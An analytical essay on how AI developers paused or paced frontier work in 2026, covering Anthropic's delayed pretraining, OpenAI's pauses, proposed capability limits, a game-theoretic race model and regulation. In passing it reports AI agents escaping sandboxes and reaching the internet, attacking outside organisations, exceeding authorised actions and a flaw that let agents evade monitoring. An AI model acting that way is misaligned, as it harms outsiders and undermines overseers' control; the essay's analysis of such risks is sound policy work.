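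On November 10, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its share sale that it had met its threshold for automated research, based on what it expected from future models. It did not think its newest released model had met the threshold, and said it was still "evaluating the implications". If Anthropic is about to develop a highly capable model, its promises about rivals will start to matter. Its promise to delay that depends on a clear lead probably won't bind it, because Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Its other promise to delay depends on strong evidence about the safety of every relevant competitor. At the end of November, Anthropic still postponed training its next model, though its written promises probably did not require it to.

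## Can AI developers slow down while they compete?

Anthropic's postponed training run is one of several cases in 2026 when a leading developer gave up time that its rivals could use. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each company always does better by rushing, none would do this voluntarily. How strongly these cases count against a race to the bottom depends on how much time the companies actually gave up and why.

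### What the companies stopped, and for how long

| Announced or reported in 2026 | Company | What it stopped or delayed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 18 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, for two weeks | It restarted its largest planned run on August 28 and began to release GPT-6 Astra on September 3 |
| August 31 | Anthropic | External hacking evaluations, and its riskier training environments for several weeks | It released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1 |
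| Late September | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | It resumed on October 1, after 11 days |
| September 28 | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | By November 22 it had a GPT-6.2 |
| November 30 | Anthropic | The start of its next model's pretraining, from November to January | It may extend the delay |

The companies announced most of these steps themselves. The exception is GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved its release. In OpenAI's internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

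OpenAI's September pause began when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company then had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, escaped their isolated environments and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training.

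OpenAI did not disclose the restart until October 23, three weeks later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before, METR and Redwood Research had described other weaknesses found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents avoid monitoring for hundreds of their actions. OpenAI told the two organizations that it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

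OpenAI's rivals continued to introduce models during its pause. Reuters reported the launch of Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, two days into the pause, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, the day before it ended. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Anthropic's plans, counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. The pauses therefore delayed some work on later models but did not stop companies from releasing new products.

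*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. If the nearest rival is three months behind, six weeks is almost half of the lead. But Anthropic will lose that much only if its next model is released six weeks later as a result. Small-scale research continues during the delay, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), and what the company learns may let it train the model faster.

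Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, suggests that Anthropic may have just finished pretraining other models, in which case its computers would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replies that a fake delay would be egregious and that someone would blow the whistle. An outside evaluator could determine whether the delay is real by comparing the new date with the schedule Anthropic had before it made the decision.

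Freedom Bunker also reports that Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. This would be a more expensive form of restraint because it directly postpones revenue. However, neither the Associated Press report on ABC News nor *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) mentions this pause.

### From pauses to pacing

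A pause ends when the company has fixed a particular problem, while pacing lasts for as long as safety work needs to keep up. The argument for pacing that drew the most attention was Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The essay links its central phrase to an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown how far a misaligned group of agents would go. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

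He had seen little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause because the models of that time could not deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have had nothing useful to study. Researchers now have useful models to study, and he thinks another year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic's six-week delay is a small beginning by that standard, since a year is almost nine times as long.

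In his second essay, on November 30, Amodei announced an experiment to go with the delay. After Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using the model in research to make later models more capable. Safety and security researchers can use it in the meantime. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

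How much a wait slows AI research depends heavily on its length. Suppose a company trains a better model every 60 days, and each one makes its research 20% faster than the last. A 14-day wait would withhold the extra speed for about a quarter of each cycle, while a 60-day wait would always keep the company's researchers one model behind. Both would give people time to examine the new model, but only the 60-day wait would do much to slow the loop in which AI improves AI. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents his company's voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

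OpenAI has proposed a different kind of limit. As early as 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers could agree to cap the yearly growth in capability. On November 22, 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a way to measure that growth in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text it has not seen, so a lower score is better. OpenAI reports its logarithm:

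| Log-perplexity on OpenAI's main test | Typical probability given to the correct next piece | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 and fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 and useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Further abilities that nobody can yet name |

The probabilities in the middle column assume that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a score that none of them will pass until they have reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. He did not name the first limit or a date.

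Training a model to reason step by step makes it much more capable without improving its perplexity. A company that had reached the limit could therefore keep making its models more capable by other means. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score almost the same, though they are nearly three years apart. Scores are also hard to compare because developers use different test texts. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief made this objection, and that Google DeepMind researchers said a low score doesn't prove that a model is accurate. Pachocki concedes that perplexity misses the gains from reasoning and that scores are hard to compare, and he treats it as one measurement among several.

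OpenAI gave up a small advantage by publishing the scores, because competitors can now see where it stands. On November 30, hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* repeated the proposal and added that the September pause had come at "a real competitive cost". The company complained that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards.

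### Why did they slow down?

OpenAI used the time to test and repair its defences, and Anthropic moved some of its model-builders to safety and security work. These actions are consistent with concern for safety. But a purely self-interested company would also have had good reasons to act, because an agent that can escape from OpenAI's research systems might leak the company's secrets or damage its machines. OpenAI's pause is therefore better evidence that safety can coincide with self-interest after an accident than that the company will accept a loss to protect the public.

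Anthropic's delay is stronger evidence of restraint, because Amodei says no incident or suspected incident prompted it. But the delay's two main purposes also serve Anthropic commercially. One is to protect the new model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The other is to improve alignment, which can make a model easier to sell.

Fear of liability probably played a part too. After July, neither company could claim in court that it had no reason to expect its agents to attack outsiders. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and some of those organisations may have claims against it. But a company mainly worried about lawsuits would probably ask for a law that protects it if it follows the rules. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes Amodei asking instead for developers to remain liable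 when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI regulations.

Critics suspect that the leading companies want to shut out cheaper rivals. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argues that large firms can more easily absorb the cost of complying with rules and more easily influence common standards. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, makes a similar argument in remarks quoted by Freedom Bunker. He says that regulation made for companies with many lawyers lets those companies write the rules and keep others out. He adds that Amodei talks a lot about aligning AI but doesn't discuss aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it.

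Amodei's proposed law would exempt smaller companies, which answers part of this objection. But a challenger would face the full burden as it reached the frontier, just when it threatened the leaders. Voluntary delay, by contrast, favors challengers. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old, and when the frontier moves more slowly, companies with lower prices can sell models closer to the best available. Self-interest is therefore a more plausible motive for the proposed rules than for the pauses.

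Anthropic's share sale may have been another motive. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto mentions the view that the September essay was marketing for the sale, though he chooses to take Amodei's worries at face value. A reputation for caution may attract some investors and customers. But the sale explains the delay less well, because Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after its shares began trading, when the company had already raised $81 billion.

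Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, according to the Associated Press. But the same essay described how Claude had helped Anthropic replace outside software with its own, so investors may have been responding more to what its agents can do than to the prospect of a slower company. Mynavi News reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell as this passage attracted attention.

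Other critics accept that the companies are worried but think they are doing far too little. Thezvi argues that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence by racing itself, and that its idea of good practice is still woefully inadequate. He also reports that evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, because the companies have trade secrets to protect. RogerDearnaley defends Anthropic in a reply under StanislavKrym's post, arguing that a company which trusts itself more than its rivals should go neither too fast nor slower than everyone else. On his invented figures, things would have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic developed AI quickly and 60% if somebody else did, so Anthropic would worsen the odds by stopping alone.

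The two sides could agree about everything Anthropic has done and still disagree about these percentages. A better test of the company's motives will come if its safety work is unfinished in January and a rival is about to overtake it. Amodei has said that Anthropic would extend the delay in that case.

### What one lab's restraint achieves in Gan's model

Gan's model of three identical labs, discussed earlier, also estimates what a lab can achieve if it slows down and the others don't. It covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower lab reaches each level of capability better prepared.

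A racing lab that finishes a month sooner gains 0.25% because its profits arrive earlier, and about 2.5% because it is more likely to win the commercial prize. One lab's delay removes only a third as much danger as the same delay by all three. A racing lab therefore accepts another month only where a month's delay by everyone would reduce the danger, added up over the whole period, by at least:

*3 × (0.25% + 2.5%) ≈ 8.3%*

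Under a common rule, all the labs slow down together and none loses its chance of the prize. Another month is then worthwhile if it reduces the danger by just 0.25%. This difference produces the main result in Gan's paper:

| Case | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab almost stops capability research | Rivals slow only partly | 57% |
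| A common rule delays everyone by at most a year | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule with no limit on the delay | 69 months | 6% |

In the second case, the restrained lab puts 0.06% of its computing power into capability research, and its rivals reduce their share from 50% to 35%. This gives 27% of the risk reduction that the same limit would give if it applied to every lab. Most of that reduction comes from the restrained lab's own cutback. Even if its rivals had not slowed at all, the risk would be about 61% by the paper's formula.

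These results depend on assumed inputs. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of competition so that racing labs would devote half their computing power to research. The model therefore shows how much difference a common rule would make if labs raced this fast, but it can't show that real labs do.

This calibration fails if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months at full speed, or if the chance of catastrophe is below about 11.8%. In either case, no strength of contest makes labs settle on the assumed 50%. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, below the 11.8% limit, though Gan argues that the risk in a full-speed race should be higher than in general estimates. Labs could still race when the calibration fails. With a shorter takeoff and the original strength of contest, they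 race even faster. But if safety knowledge did not improve with time, slowing down would only prolong the danger.

The calculation of 69 months leaves out what customers and patients would lose by waiting, so it isn't a recommendation either. The model also can't be used to test Anthropic's claim that a careful company makes the industry safer by staying at the front, because all the labs in it are equally careful. Each lab chooses its pace only once, so the model leaves out the mutual restraint that Fudenberg and Koh found possible when firms can respond to each other.

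### What could bind every rival?

| Measure | Who has to follow it | Limit on speed | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The six companies that signed | None | None; it is voluntary |
| California's law on frontier models | Large developers | None | Fines |
| The EU's AI Act | Developers that offer models in the EU | None on research | Fines, or removal of a model from the market |
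| Amodei's proposed federal law | Frontier developers | A waiting period and capability thresholds | Regulators could block training, internal use or release |
| OpenAI's proposed standards | Developers that agree to them | Capability thresholds | Not specified |

On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal safety controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord has no terms on the pace of development, so Gan concludes that it would not slow the race. The accord could still reduce the risk by increasing safety work. If every lab in the model raised its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. It would fall further if the labs did not speed up in response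 to the lower danger. With a common limit on speed, the same safety work would reduce the chance to about 4%.

State and European laws have penalties, but they mainly require developers to assess risks, take precautions and publish reports. A company can do all this while developing as fast as it likes. Amodei's proposal would go further by having government agencies, or testers they license, examine models for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. Regulators could stop a model before the company used it internally. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed.

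The proposal's weak point is the standard that a model would have to meet. Amodei would leave the capability thresholds to a qualified agency, and thezvi doubts that anyone can write risk-report requirements that a determined company couldn't satisfy on paper. The politics are also uncertain. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but in September President Trump rejected the call to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further than pacing and have a bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Any law may also arrive late. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Tolkien's slow Treebeard.

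An agreement between companies could be quicker, but competition law is an obstacle. Courts usually condemn an agreement between rivals to fix prices or restrict output without considering whether it did any good. A promise by the leading AI companies to hold back better models could look like such an agreement, and it might harm customers. American authorities judge many research ventures and technical standards more leniently, under a "rule of reason" that weighs benefits against harm to competition. Gan thinks this distinction could allow safety standards and limits on research while forbidding deals on prices, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless.

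Companies can't be sure which agreements antitrust law allows. Gan cites a law firm's warning that even the accord's promise of regular meetings to set standards may raise antitrust concerns. In his September essay, Amodei calls some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" without government support. OpenAI's plan is the most exposed to this problem because it relies on standards that developers agree among themselves. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that the plan gives governments no specific role and names neither a verifier nor a penalty. A law ordering each company to wait would avoid the antitrust problem because the companies would not need to make an agreement with each other.

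American law would not bind developers in China. Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If American companies moved at half speed while Chinese ones kept their present pace, a 6-month lead would last a year and a 12-month lead two years. The common rule in Gan's model delays the end of the takeoff by more than four years, which is longer than either lead would last. This calculation is too pessimistic if Chinese developers depend on copying American models, because they would then slow down as well. Amodei would also restrict China's access to advanced chips and to foreign data centres. But Chinese state media have described his call for pacing as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly, which is a bad sign for the global agreement he eventually wants.

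A regulator can require tests before a developer publishes a model's weights, but afterwards anyone can copy the model, remove its safeguards and use it to help build the next one. A waiting period would not apply to those copies unless the law also covered the people who run them. A common rule could still slow the companies at the frontier, which need huge data centres that a government can find, but it would have less effect on those who follow a year behind with a downloaded model.
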